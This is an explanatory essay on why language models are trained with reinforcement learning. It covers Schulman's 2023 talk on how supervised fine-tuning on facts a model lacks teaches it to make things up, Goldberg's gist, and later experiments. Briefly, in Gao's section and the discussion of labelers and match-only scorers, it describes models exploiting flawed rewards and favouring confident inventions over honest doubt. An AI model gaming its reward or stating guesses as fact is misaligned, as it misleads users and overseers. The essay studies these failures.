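# Why reinforcement learning for language models: Schulman's talk and Goldberg's gist of April 2023

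## Schulman's talk: how copying human answers can teach a model to make things up

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way before releasing it in November 2022. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as now only one component of post-training, the set of techniques that make a raw language model useful. In early 2023, however, RLHF drew most of the attention.

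RLHF needs a steady supply of human judgments and is much harder to run than plain imitation. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) wrote that he had puzzled for a while over why learning to imitate human-written answers should not be enough. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) had already reported that labelers preferred the answers of InstructGPT, the RLHF-trained forerunner of ChatGPT, to those of a model trained on human demonstrations alone about 73% of the time. That figure does not explain why RLHF did better. In April 2023, John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI and one of the paper's authors, offered the explanation that imitation can teach a model to state things it has no grounds for, and that reinforcement learning can correct the habit.

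### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. It learns grammar, style and a great many facts this way, but it does not learn to consistently respond to questions with answers. Goldberg notes that a pretrained model given a question may answer it or write more questions, since both can follow a question in ordinary text.

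Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) supplies the habit. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model continues its next-token training on these demonstrations. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts. If $x$ is a prompt and $y$ the demonstrated answer, a string of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, then training lowers the loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

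where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns. The loss would be zero for a model that was certain to write exactly what the labeler wrote, and it grows as the labeler's answer becomes less probable. Researchers also call this behavior cloning, or learning from demonstrations.

The next stage builds the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Labelers for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and every ranking yielded a set of pairs with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. For each pair the reward model $r$ learns by lowering

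$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The difference between two scores then stands for the log odds that a labeler will prefer one answer to the other.

Last comes reinforcement learning (RL). The model receives a prompt, writes an answer of its own, and gets the reward model's score for it. An algorithm named PPO, which Schulman had helped to devise, adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity it raises, averaged over prompts and the model's answers, is

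$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The second term, called the KL penalty, reduces the model's reward as it drifts away from its SFT version, because text unlike anything in the reward model's training data can easily get a high score it doesn't deserve. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some ordinary pretraining to limit the drop in performance on standard language tests.

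According to Lambert, SFT trains the model token by token toward one specific response, while RLHF rates a response as a whole and can mark it as bad. For Schulman's argument, it matters just as much who writes the text, which is a person drawing on their own knowledge in SFT and the model itself in RL.

### Facts the model has and facts it lacks

Schulman gave a lecture on the progress and challenges of RLHF at UC Berkeley on April 19, 2023. According to UC Berkeley EECS's biography for the event, he earned his doctorate in the department in 2016 and at the time led a team at OpenAI working on ChatGPT and RLHF. The news site The Decoder reported the talk under the title "RL and Truthfulness - Towards TruthGPT". TruthGPT was Elon Musk's name for an "honest" language model that his company wanted to build.

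A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Schulman divided hallucinations roughly into wrong guesses, where the model's best estimate is false, and pattern completion. Pattern completion includes cases where a model fails to express its uncertainty, accepts a false premise in the prompt, or carries on with a mistake it made earlier. These errors follow fairly directly from next-token training. In print, a question about the year in which a novelist won a prize is usually followed by a year, so a model that continues the pattern will give one even if the novelist never won. Schulman had described the mechanism in 2022 on the podcast Talk RL, where he said that a pretrained model must in effect work out what sort of writer produced the prompt and then continue in that style.

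To explain how fine-tuning can teach a model to make things up, Schulman suggested that a pretrained network contains something like a knowledge graph, with facts stored as labeled links between things. For example, a link labeled "genre" connects *Star Wars* to science fiction. Fine-tuning then teaches the model a function that turns information in this graph into words. The function can be small because the facts are already in the network. The argument requires only that the network contains some facts and not others, and that fine-tuning mostly shapes how the model uses the facts it has. The network doesn't have to store them in exactly this form.

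Suppose a fine-tuning example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and gives the answer "Sci-Fi". The pretrained model already has that fact, so the example teaches it to look up a stored fact and state it. Now suppose another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the answer *Solo*, but the film never appeared in the pretraining text. The answer is correct, but the model has no stored fact to look up. Because the loss still pushes it to give a title, the example teaches it to write a plausible film title without a stored fact behind it. An honest "I don't know" would count as an error, since any probability the model gives to those words reduces the probability left for *Solo*.

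A fine-tuning set with no false statements can therefore train a model to make things up. The Decoder reports that Schulman also described the opposite failure, in which training on incorrect answers can lead a network to withhold information. If a labeler gives a wrong answer or says they don't know when the model has the right answer stored, fitting that example trains the model not to use the stored answer.

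So the same demonstration may help one model and harm another, depending on what information each has stored. Ideally, labelers would write only answers that draw on information the model has stored, but they don't know what that is. Schulman expected the same problem when the demonstrations come from another model, as they do when small models are trained on ChatGPT's output.

The problem affects some kinds of prompt more than others. Ouyang and colleagues sorted the prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model by use and found that 12.4% were open question answering and 45.6% were free generation of text. A request for a short biography gives a model many more chances to make the *Solo* error than a request for a story about a frog. Schulman's 2023 talk argued for the mechanism but offered no controlled measurement of it. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024)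 called it an often-made conjecture and then tested it, and *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cited several controlled studies that had found the effect.

### An earlier version, with a formula

The idea was older than the talk. Leo Gao, who went on to write a paper on reward models with Schulman, had set it out in December 2021, and in a form that shows exactly what goes wrong. Let $x$ be what a human demonstrator says or does, and let $h$ be information that the demonstrator has and the model lacks. A model that imitates the demonstrator as well as it can must average over everything $h$ might have been:

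$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h).$$

Drawing an answer from the left-hand side is the same as carrying out the right-hand side in two steps. The model first guesses the missing information by drawing a value of $h$ from its prior. It then acts as a person would who had observed that value.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a labeler knows the title of the Han Solo film and always states it with confidence. The model has never seen the title, and from everything else it has read it gives *Solo* a probability of 0.3 and spreads the other 0.7 over titles that sound equally plausible. Its best imitation of the labeler is to name *Solo* three times in ten and some other title seven times in ten, sounding certain every time. These answers are the best prediction the model can make of what the labeler will write, but most of them are false, and the model states them with a confidence it copied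 from someone who knew the title.

Gao's concern extended beyond trivia. A demonstrator who knows more than the model will ask fewer clarifying questions than the model should, and the model will learn to ask as few and guess the rest. A demonstrator who is better at mental arithmetic will use a calculator less often than the model should, even when both have the same facts in front of them. One could in principle put everything the demonstrator knows into the prompt, but people leave too much unsaid, and Gao thought the worst part was that nothing in the output reveals that information was missing. Conversely, a model that knows more than its demonstrator will gather information it does not need and then discard it, so as to decide as badly as the demonstrator would.

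Gao expected RL to help, because an agent that is consistently overconfident or underconfident gets less reward than a calibrated one, whose confidence matches how often it is right. But Gao noted that a model may learn to exploit a reward that fails to capture what people want. The usual KL penalty also penalizes a change in calibration at the same rate as any other change, so Gao doubted that tuning its strength would be enough.

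OpenAI had adopted this diagnosis by the time ChatGPT came out. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) listed plausible but incorrect answers among the limitations and named supervised training as one cause, because "the ideal answer depends on what the model knows" rather than on what the human demonstrator knows.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Schulman still saw a use for imitation. He said the fine-tuning data should include examples in which the answer communicates uncertainty, challenges a premise or admits an error. Behavior cloning can teach a model how to give such answers but not when to give them, because that depends on the information stored in the model, which the labeler writing the example cannot see. If a labeler writes "I'm not sure" for a question that the model could have answered, the example is another mismatch. Schulman proposed using RL to teach the timing,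 since it lets a model learn what he called the "behavioral boundaries", meaning where to answer flatly and where to hedge.

This works only if something inside the model distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it cannot. Suppose an internal signal is high when the model has stored the relevant fact and low when it hasn't. During RL, the model answers thousands of questions in its own words. Its unhedged answers are wrong more often when the signal is low, and wrong answers lower its score, so training can teach it to hedge when the signal is low. A model without such a signal could learn only a blanket rule, such as hedging on every question about film titles or on none.

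Schulman thought the signal exists, at least for simple questions, and had explained why in the Talk RL interview. Next-token training rewards honest probabilities. If a token follows in a fraction $p$ of cases and the model gives it probability $q$, the average loss is $-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$, which is smallest when $q=p$. So when a model puts 80% on a token, it is right about 80% of the time. From this Schulman inferred that models also have the information they need to be calibrated about whole statements, and that getting one to express its uncertainty about as well as a person does was not an insurmountable problem. This is only an inference, and he conceded that a model has a hard time with questions at the edge of its knowledge, which are the ones where the boundary matters.

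### The limits he named

The scheme is simplest for short questions with short answers. ChatGPT mostly writes long answers, and Schulman said it is extremely rare for one of these to be entirely wrong. True and false statements are mixed together, sometimes with only one error in a hundred lines of code, and some statements are misleading without being false. A single score for the whole answer gives little indication of which line was wrong. The right score is also hard to determine, because a change can make an answer more informative but less accurate.

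Another difficulty was that the reward model OpenAI was using predicted which of two answers people would think better, but gave no effective signal of how much better, or how much more correct, that answer was. Because of the loss function, the gap between two scores reflects how reliably labelers prefer one answer, so a small improvement in wording that every labeler notices can produce a wider gap than a false date that half of them miss. To teach a model when to answer and when to hedge, the reward needs to penalize an invented answer more than an admission of doubt, and Schulman wanted reward functions to move in that direction.

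Labelers often lack the information to check a statement. They approve of "what's convincing, what sounds right", as The Decoder quotes Schulman, and a confident invention may sound better than a correct hedge. The instructions labelers receive can add to this bias. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to put helpfulness to the user first during training when the criteria conflicted, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. Later that year Schulman (2023), in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, described the method as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what people want and what they get.

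These admissions weaken the case for RLHF more than the case for RL. The knowledge graph argument shows that a model needs feedback on its own answers, and that the feedback must depend on whether those answers are true. RLHF as OpenAI practiced it supplied this feedback but tied it only loosely to truth. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it acknowledged that it had no source of truth during RL training, and that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

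Schulman's other remedy, retrieval, addresses the lack of a source of truth. In WebGPT, a 2021 project he co-authored, OpenAI connected a language model to a web browser. The model issued searches, clicked on links and quoted useful passages, then wrote an answer with citations. With the relevant text in front of it, the model depends less on its stored knowledge, and a labeler who doesn't know the subject can check whether the source supports the claim. On Talk RL, Schulman doubted that the raters could have judged such varied questions without the citations. Even with them, a single comparison might take half an hour and yield one usable bit of information, namely which answer was better. Adding the raters' separate scores for factual accuracy or coherence brought little improvement. For harder material, he looked to other models for help. One model writes an answer, another writes a critique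 of its flaws, and the human reads both before judging the answer.

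## Goldberg's gist: three arguments for reinforcement learning

Goldberg is a professor of computer science at Bar-Ilan University and research director of the Israeli branch of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He published *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) as a gist, a page on the code-hosting site GitHub where readers can comment. The first comment was posted on April 22, three days after Schulman's talk.

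Goldberg wondered why anyone would choose RL over imitation, given the cost of human judgments and the problem of credit assignment, since the score arrives only at the end of an answer and doesn't show which part earned it. He had come up with a theoretical argument for RL, based on negative feedback, and found it "somewhat convincing". Schulman's talk gave him another argument, which he thought showed that RL was necessary. Goldberg describes the gist as mostly Schulman's argument in more words, plus some points that Schulman did not make explicitly but had surely thought about.

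### What counts as reinforcement learning

In the gist, RL means that the model writes its own answer and a scoring mechanism rates it, or the model writes several answers and the mechanism picks the best. Goldberg knew that many researchers reserve the term for a particular family of credit-assignment techniques, but for his purposes, any method that uses an external scoring function was RL, "regardless of its mechanics".

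Reinforcement learning can be as simple as letting a model write several answers to each prompt, keeping the ones that a checker accepts, and fine-tuning the model on those with the ordinary SFT loss. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) calls this a form of offline RL, which uses a fixed set of answers collected beforehand. It differs from SFT only in who wrote the text and how it was selected. So when Goldberg concludes that developers must use RL, he is saying that a model needs outside judgment of its own answers, not that it needs PPO or human feedback in particular.

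On May 29, 2023, a commenter named saetlan asked whether a supervised loss on preferences would do, without the RL part. That same month, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that it could. Their method, DPO, starts from the RLHF objective of a high reward with a penalty for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model. The best policy for that objective has a known form, which one can solve for the reward. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of an answer is

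$$s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Putting this in place of $r$ in the reward model's loss gives

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big).$$

The prompt-only term cancels, so the language model can learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. There is no separate reward model, and the language model generates no text during training.

Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as free of RL, but it arguably counts as RL under Goldberg's definition, because an outside judge chose the preferred answers. It may still lack feedback on the model's own answers, which his main argument requires. Developers often reuse public preference data in which another model wrote the answers, and judgments of those answers are little evidence of what the model being trained has learned.

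Later comparisons suggest that fresh answers matter more than the choice of loss. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO on newly written answers with GRPO, an RL algorithm in the narrow sense. The two performed about equally well, and both strongly outperformed offline training. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why online training does better, given that passing preferences through a reward model can only lose information. It proves that under idealized assumptions the online and offline routes share the same best solutions. The explanation its summarization experiments did not rule out is that a good answer is often easier to recognize than to write, so a learned reward model narrows the search.

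### Diversity

The most intuitive complaint about SFT is that it trains a model to reproduce one person's exact words when many other wordings would be just as good. Goldberg adds that the labeler's phrasing may be hard for the model to learn, even though the model could already produce an equally valid one. He is not convinced that this is a core issue, because supervised learning works very well in practice and RL is difficult.

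The premise is correct for any single example. *ProFit* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the SFT loss raises the probability of the labeler's token and lowers that of every alternative, including valid paraphrases. The effect is milder over many labelers, because the average loss is lowest for a model that varies its wording as much as they do.

The obvious supervised remedy is to supply several answers per prompt. When Liu and colleagues trained on three reference answers instead of one, scores rose slightly on some reasoning tasks but fell from 34.1% to 33.5% on a set of hard science questions. Their own method worked better. It skips the tokens in the labeler's answer to which the model gives a low probability, because they consider these mostly replaceable wording. For one model with 4 billion parameters, ordinary SFT cut accuracy on school math problems from 82.5% to 55.4%,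 whereas the new method raised it to 87.6%. The gain over SFT was far smaller for some other models. Training a model to copy exact words can evidently make it much less accurate, but here a change to supervised training fixed the problem.

Goldberg was right to be cautious about the diversity argument, because RL doesn't reliably produce variety either. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 answers per prompt from versions of the open model Olmo 3 and measured how much they differed in meaning. SFT on the reasoning of just two other models removed 62% of the pretrained model's diversity, while SFT on data from a wider mix of sources removed 38%. Versions that went straight from pretraining to RL kept 93%, but this is limited support for the argument because they had also changed less. On school math problems, they answered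 49–61% correctly at the first attempt, against 56% for the pretrained model and 93% for the one trained on reasoning. When RL followed SFT on the wider mix, it removed a further 37% of the original diversity on these problems, because the reward concentrated the model on one dominant way to solve them.

### Negative feedback

Demonstrations show a learner only correct answers. In RL, the learner can also try its own answer and be told that it is wrong. Goldberg argues that this makes the learner much more powerful, because a careless or hostile demonstrator can leave out important examples and so mislead a learner that only sees demonstrations. If the learner can ask whether its own guess is correct, a truthful teacher has to reveal the mistake.

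Suppose a teacher has a set of numbers in mind and shows 4, 8, 12 and 16. A cautious learner picks the narrowest rule that fits, multiples of four. If the set is all even numbers, the teacher can leave this mistake uncorrected forever by showing only multiples of four. A bolder learner guesses even numbers. If the set is multiples of four, no further example will contradict that guess, since every multiple of four is even. Either learner can find out which of the two rules is right by asking whether 6 is in the set.

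The bold learner's mistake resembles hallucination, since its rule admits false things along with everything that is true. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) recounts Gold's classic result that, for most collections of languages, no learner can work out which language it is seeing from correct examples alone, even if the teacher eventually shows every correct string. A "language" here is a set of strings, which can stand for the set of true statements. But Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that a learner can identify the right language in any countable collection if it may ask unlimited questions about whether strings belong to the language. They also found collections in which withholding a single example makes it impossible to learn to produce correct new strings.

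Still, a language model doesn't have to identify the whole truth to say true things. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for any countable collection, a learner can eventually produce only correct new strings from correct examples alone. Bai and colleagues found that a finite number of questions adds nothing to this ability. But a model can avoid errors by sticking to a small safe subset, which limits its range. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) that, for most collections, a large class of models, including those that predict the next token, cannot combine full range with freedom from error. If the learner also sees labeled errors, some method can achieve both for every countable collection.

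Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, reached a similar result for a detector that must decide whether a model hallucinates. Detection is usually impossible from correct examples alone, but always possible when the detector also gets examples labeled as incorrect. They present this as theoretical support for RLHF. The support is indirect, since these theorems assume unlimited data and labels that are never wrong, and RLHF labelers often can't tell whether an answer is correct. Negative feedback also doesn't have to come through RL in the narrow sense, since a labeled error can train an ordinary classifier and DPO learns from rejected answers. The SFT loss also lowers the probability of false answers, but it does the same to true answers that the labeler didn't write.

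### The core argument

Goldberg thought both of these arguments rested on things that "may or may not hold in practice". He said that the one he took from Schulman "provably holds", though only for one of three ways in which people use a language model:

- **Text-grounded:** the user supplies a text and asks for a summary, a translation or a fact found in it.
- **Knowledge-seeking:** the user asks something like what commonly causes flu, and the model must answer from what it has stored.
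- **Creative:** the user asks for a story or something similar, where truth is not the point.

In text-grounded use, the labeler and the model have the same text in front of them, so the model can learn to find the answer where the labeler found it. Research on simulated control tasks supports this exemption. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) describes an agent in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. Its teacher can see the goal and walks straight to it, but the agent can see only a few steps, so the best it can do by imitation is to step left or right at random until an end comes into view. It would do better to pick a direction and turn back if necessary, but the teacher never needs to turn back. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) calls this mismatch in information the imitation gap. In *RAIL* (2026), four imitation methods matched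 or nearly matched the teachers in all four test environments after students received the same information as their teachers.

A labeler answers a knowledge-seeking question from their own knowledge. As in Schulman's example, SFT on that answer helps if the model has the same information. If it doesn't, Goldberg argues, the model may simply memorize the question and answer, which is harmless but of little use because fine-tuning is meant to improve answers to new questions. Or the model may generalize and learn to make things up.

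The commenter saetlan could not see how true answers would teach a model to lie. Another commenter, disperaller, replied that fine-tuning on the populations of some countries, for example, teaches the model to respond with a number without telling it the populations of the other countries.

Suppose people write 100 demonstrations and the model knows the answers to 60. For each of the other 40, its best guess puts a probability of 0.1 on the labeler's answer. A model that always answers has a loss of $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$ on each. A model that says "I don't know" nine times in ten when it lacks the answer gives the labeler's answer a probability of 0.01, so its loss on each is about 4.6. The two models have the same loss on the 60 known answers, so the second model's total loss is about 92 higher. SFT therefore favors always answering.

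Now suppose there are 100 new questions. The model again has the knowledge to answer 60 and can guess 4 of the other 40 correctly. To keep the comparison simple, the cautious model now abstains on all 40. A right answer scores 1 and an abstention scores 0.

| What the model has learned | Right | False | "I don't know" | Total if a false answer scores −1 | Total if a false answer scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
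| Always answer | 64 | 36 | 0 | 28 | 64 |
| Answer only when it knows | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

RL with a penalty for false answers favors the cautious model, as Goldberg says. He grants that an invented answer will sometimes be right and earn a reward, but expects the bad scores to outweigh those rewards in the long run. Without the penalty, RL favors making things up, as SFT does.

### What the proof would need

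The SFT side of this calculation holds exactly, because abstaining never lowers the loss when the labeler gave an answer. Goldberg's conclusion also requires further assumptions, most importantly that the model learns "always answer" and not "answer when you know". The 60 known examples fit both rules equally well. The other 40 favor "always answer", but a large network can also reduce its loss on them by memorizing 40 facts, which doesn't determine how it will behave on new questions. Only an experiment can show which happens, because the result depends on the network, the data and the length of training.

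Like Schulman's version, the argument also needs a model with some internal sign of what it knows, and scores that track truth.

Developers can test what the model knows and so avoid unknown examples, which Goldberg assumes they can't do. They could put each question to the pretrained model several times, compare its answers with the labeler's, and replace the labeler's answer with "I don't know" wherever the model fails. The training that follows would be plain SFT. By Goldberg's definition, the whole procedure might still count as RL, since an outside scorer judged the model's own answers. If so, his claim that truthful answering requires RL is hard to refute, but it gives no reason to prefer PPO to well-prepared supervised data.

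### Teaching a model to abstain

Without such a test, SFT can teach only crude rules for when to abstain. Goldberg gives the example of never answering questions about people, which he considers a very weak proxy for abstaining when the model doesn't know. RL can only reinforce what the model produces, so it can't reward abstaining if the model never says "I don't know". Like Schulman, Goldberg proposes demonstrating some abstentions first and then using RL. He worries that under either method the model would learn to say "I don't know" too often.

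One possible remedy was a reward that is very high for a correct answer, medium-low for abstaining and strongly negative for a wrong answer. If these are worth $a$, $b$ and $-c$, then a model with probability $p$ of being right gains by answering when

$$pa - (1-p)c > b, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{b+c}{a+c}.$$

With $a=1$, $b=0.1$ and $c=2$, for example, the model should answer only when it is more than 70% likely to be right. A larger penalty makes it more cautious. Choosing these values means deciding how many useful answers to give up to prevent one false one, and Goldberg warned that they were not easy to get right.

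### Learning from another model's answers

Schulman's warning about demonstrations written by another model applied to a method that had recently become popular. In March 2023, Stanford researchers had released Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 examples that GPT-3.5 had generated, and many open-source projects used the same method. According to The Decoder's *How ChatGPT data poisons open-source models*, Schulman thought it could make hallucination significantly worse, by giving the smaller model thousands of examples of answering questions it doesn't know the answers to.

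Goldberg made the same prediction for knowledge-seeking questions, but he expected the recipe to work well for teaching a model to follow instructions. He also expected the reverse problem, that the smaller model would learn to withhold a correct answer because GPT had abstained. He proposed training these models with RL too, which raised the question of how anyone outside a large company could afford it.

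### Scoring without people

Goldberg proposed automating the scoring. Judging whether two texts mean the same thing, or whether one contains facts missing from the other, is a text-grounded task, which SFT teaches well. A developer could therefore keep the human-written answers but, instead of training the model to copy them, let it write its own and use a separate comparison model to score them against the human ones. A valid paraphrase would get full marks, while invented facts would lower the score even if they sounded convincing. The scheme still depends on people to write correct reference answers, and it could wrongly penalize a true detail that the labeler left out.

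Automatic scoring has since become a standard part of RL for language models, often in a simpler form. For math problems, the training code in *Compute as Teacher* (2025) extracts the final answer from the model's text and checks it by string matching. String matching works better for numbers than for prose. In an example from *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026), a model correctly named the three countries that signed the Triple Entente, but the automatic check marked the answer as a hallucination because the wording differed from the reference. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a form of RLHF closer to what Goldberg had in mind, in which a language model judges the answers and, for some tasks, compares them with the correct one.

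These methods make it practical to score a model's own answers on a large scale, as Goldberg wanted. But a scorer that only checks for a match gives zero to both "I don't know" and an invented answer, so it rewards guessing, as in the last column of the table.

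## Does supervised fine-tuning cause hallucination? The objections and the experiments

Most of the early comments under Goldberg's gist were friendly. One reader asked to publish a Chinese translation, and another, KastanDay, called it an excellent synthesis of Schulman's talk. But a commenter named eminorhan called the arguments "very handwavy and unconvincing" and wrote that one of Schulman's own papers, the InstructGPT paper, had found the reverse. In that paper, models trained with SFT alone made things up less often than both pretrained GPT-3 and the models that had gone on to RLHF.

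### The InstructGPT numbers

The published numbers support eminorhan. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the January 2022 announcement of the models, reports hallucination rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the SFT models and 17.2% for InstructGPT. By this measure, SFT cut the hallucination rate by about four-fifths, and RLHF then more than doubled it.

A commenter, tomatopuree, replied that these results combine three model sizes, and that SFT beat RLHF only at the largest size and by a small margin. That is hard to reconcile with the combined gap of 9.4 points. If SFT had no advantage at the two smaller sizes, its advantage at the largest would have to be at least that big, provided the mix of sizes was the same for both methods. The commenter also counted failures to follow instructions as hallucinations, which favors RLHF, but those failures are a different problem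 from hallucination.

A better reply is that the low hallucination figure for SFT doesn't contradict Goldberg, because it comes from text-grounded tasks, which he had exempted from his argument and expected SFT to handle well. Ouyang and colleagues measured hallucination only on "closed-domain" tasks, where the answer should contain only information from the user's text. A summary that gives a date the article never mentions would count, but a wrong answer to a trivia question would not. Summarization, extraction and question answering from a supplied text made up only 8.7% of the prompts they sorted by use.

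The figures do count against the broader claim that RLHF reduces hallucination in general. Response length may explain part of the gap. On a separate test of toxic language, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the SFT model was writing very short or degenerate responses, and a model that writes less has fewer chances to invent things.

The paper also includes a knowledge-seeking test, TruthfulQA. Its 817 short questions invite popular misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. The largest models, with 175 billion parameters, scored as follows under a plain question-and-answer prompt.

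| Model | False | True but uninformative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 71.6% | 3.3% | 25.1% |
| After SFT alone | 48.5% | 24.4% | 27.1% |
| InstructGPT | 28.8% | 2.3% | 68.9% |

False answers became less common after SFT at all three model sizes, though by only about one point at the smallest. Eminorhan could have cited this result too. But nearly all of the large model's improvement came from answers that were true but uninformative, whereas RLHF produced many more answers that were both true and informative. Neither result tests Schulman's mechanism directly, because a model that repeats a popular myth has often been trained on the correction as well, so it may not be missing the fact.

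### Can the model just learn the new fact?

KastanDay understood Schulman to be discussing fine-tuning that adjusts only the last few layers of a network and leaves its stored facts unchanged. In practice, developers usually train all the weights or use a less demanding method such as LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. KastanDay saw no reason for the argument to hold when all the weights can change, because the model would then learn the new fact much as it does in pretraining. Another commenter, rama100, agreed, arguing that after training on the *Solo* example, the model is more likely to answer *Solo* next time, "which is what we want". Rama100 had emailed Schulman about this and received no reply.

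But learning about *Solo* gives the model no information about other films missing from its training data. KastanDay also assumed that pretraining doesn't teach a model to make things up, but there is evidence that it does. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch on invented biographies, each giving a person's birthplace, employer and four other details. As soon as the networks began to learn facts about individuals, they began to make overconfident predictions about people who weren't in the training data.

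A third commenter, ajitvr, pointed to arithmetic. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had described a model that could add two 40-digit numbers but made mistakes when one of them had 25 digits. Further training on the kind of sum it had been getting wrong reportedly fixed this. But addition follows a rule, so each correct sum is evidence about all the others. Schulman's argument applies to facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the titles of films.

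### Training on facts the model lacks

In May 2024 Zorik Gekhman and colleagues published a direct test, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, which cites both Schulman's talk and Goldberg's gist. They fine-tuned all the weights of PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. The questions, such as where a place is or who founded a company, came from a database of facts, and the model had to answer them with no text to consult.

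First they had to find out what the pretrained model knew. They asked it each question with ten prompts, each containing four sample questions with answers. For every prompt they recorded the model's top answer and 16 random samples, or 170 answers per question. They used these answers to sort the questions into four grades.

| Grade | How the pretrained model answered | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
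| Highly known | Top answer right under every prompt | 24% |
| Maybe known | Top answer right under some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Top answer never right, but some samples right | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers right | 36% |

They then built fine-tuning sets of 6,142 examples, varying the share of unknown examples, and trained a model on each set for 50 epochs, or passes through the set. By the end, each model gave the expected answer to every training question. The test questions were about other people and places, so the models had to answer them from what they had learned in pretraining. A model that scored lower than another was therefore missing more questions that it had once been able to answer.

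The model learned unknown examples much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on held-out questions peaked after five to ten epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones. To see whether the unknown examples were harmful or merely useless, the researchers removed them and trained on the rest. When training stopped at the peak, the results were almost identical with and without them. After 50 epochs, the model trained with the unknown examples was clearly worse, and the gap grew with their share of the training data.

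The clearest contrast comes from training sets that contained only one grade. The last two columns give accuracy on the highly known questions alone.

| Training set | All questions, stopped early | All questions, 50 epochs | Highly known, stopped early | Highly known, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known only | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known only | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
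| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

By definition, the pretrained model's top answer to the highly known questions had been correct under every prompt. After long training on correct answers to other questions, the model missed 44% of them. The table also qualifies Schulman's advice that labelers should stick to what the model already knows. The best training examples were facts the model knew only unreliably, because they taught it to use such facts without making it lose the ones it knew well.

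Across all the mixtures, a simple formula described the accuracy well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}.$$

Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and the other two terms count the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. Learning an unknown example therefore lowered accuracy slightly more than learning a known one raised it. In a set that is half unknown, learning the whole unknown half should lower accuracy by about four points. The observed accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% at the end.

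This refutes KastanDay's objection. The researchers trained every weight, and the model did learn the new facts, but it still got worse at answering other questions. It even got worse at seven kinds of question that were absent from the training data, although the coefficients there were smaller, at +3.2 and −3.0. For example, learning where one place is could make the model worse at naming the founder of an unrelated company. The harm appeared just when the model was memorizing the unknown examples, whereas Goldberg had thought that merely memorizing them would do no harm.

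### What early stopping does to the argument

The early-stopping result largely supports the sceptics. A developer who checks accuracy on held-out questions and stops when it peaks can fine-tune on a mixed set of examples with almost no added hallucination and without any RL. Goldberg's claim that supervised training teaches the model to lie is too strong for SFT in general, but it holds when training continues until the model has learned many facts it didn't already know.

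It is unclear how often that happens in practice. Gekhman and colleagues warn that early stopping may work less well on a mixture of many tasks, because each task can have a different best stopping point. Developers may also have reasons to train for longer. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 epochs, even though the loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after the first, because both the reward model's scores and human ratings kept improving. They started RL from models fine-tuned for only two epochs. The best number of epochs depends on the dataset, but a developer who stops when people like the answers best may stop well after the answers are most accurate.

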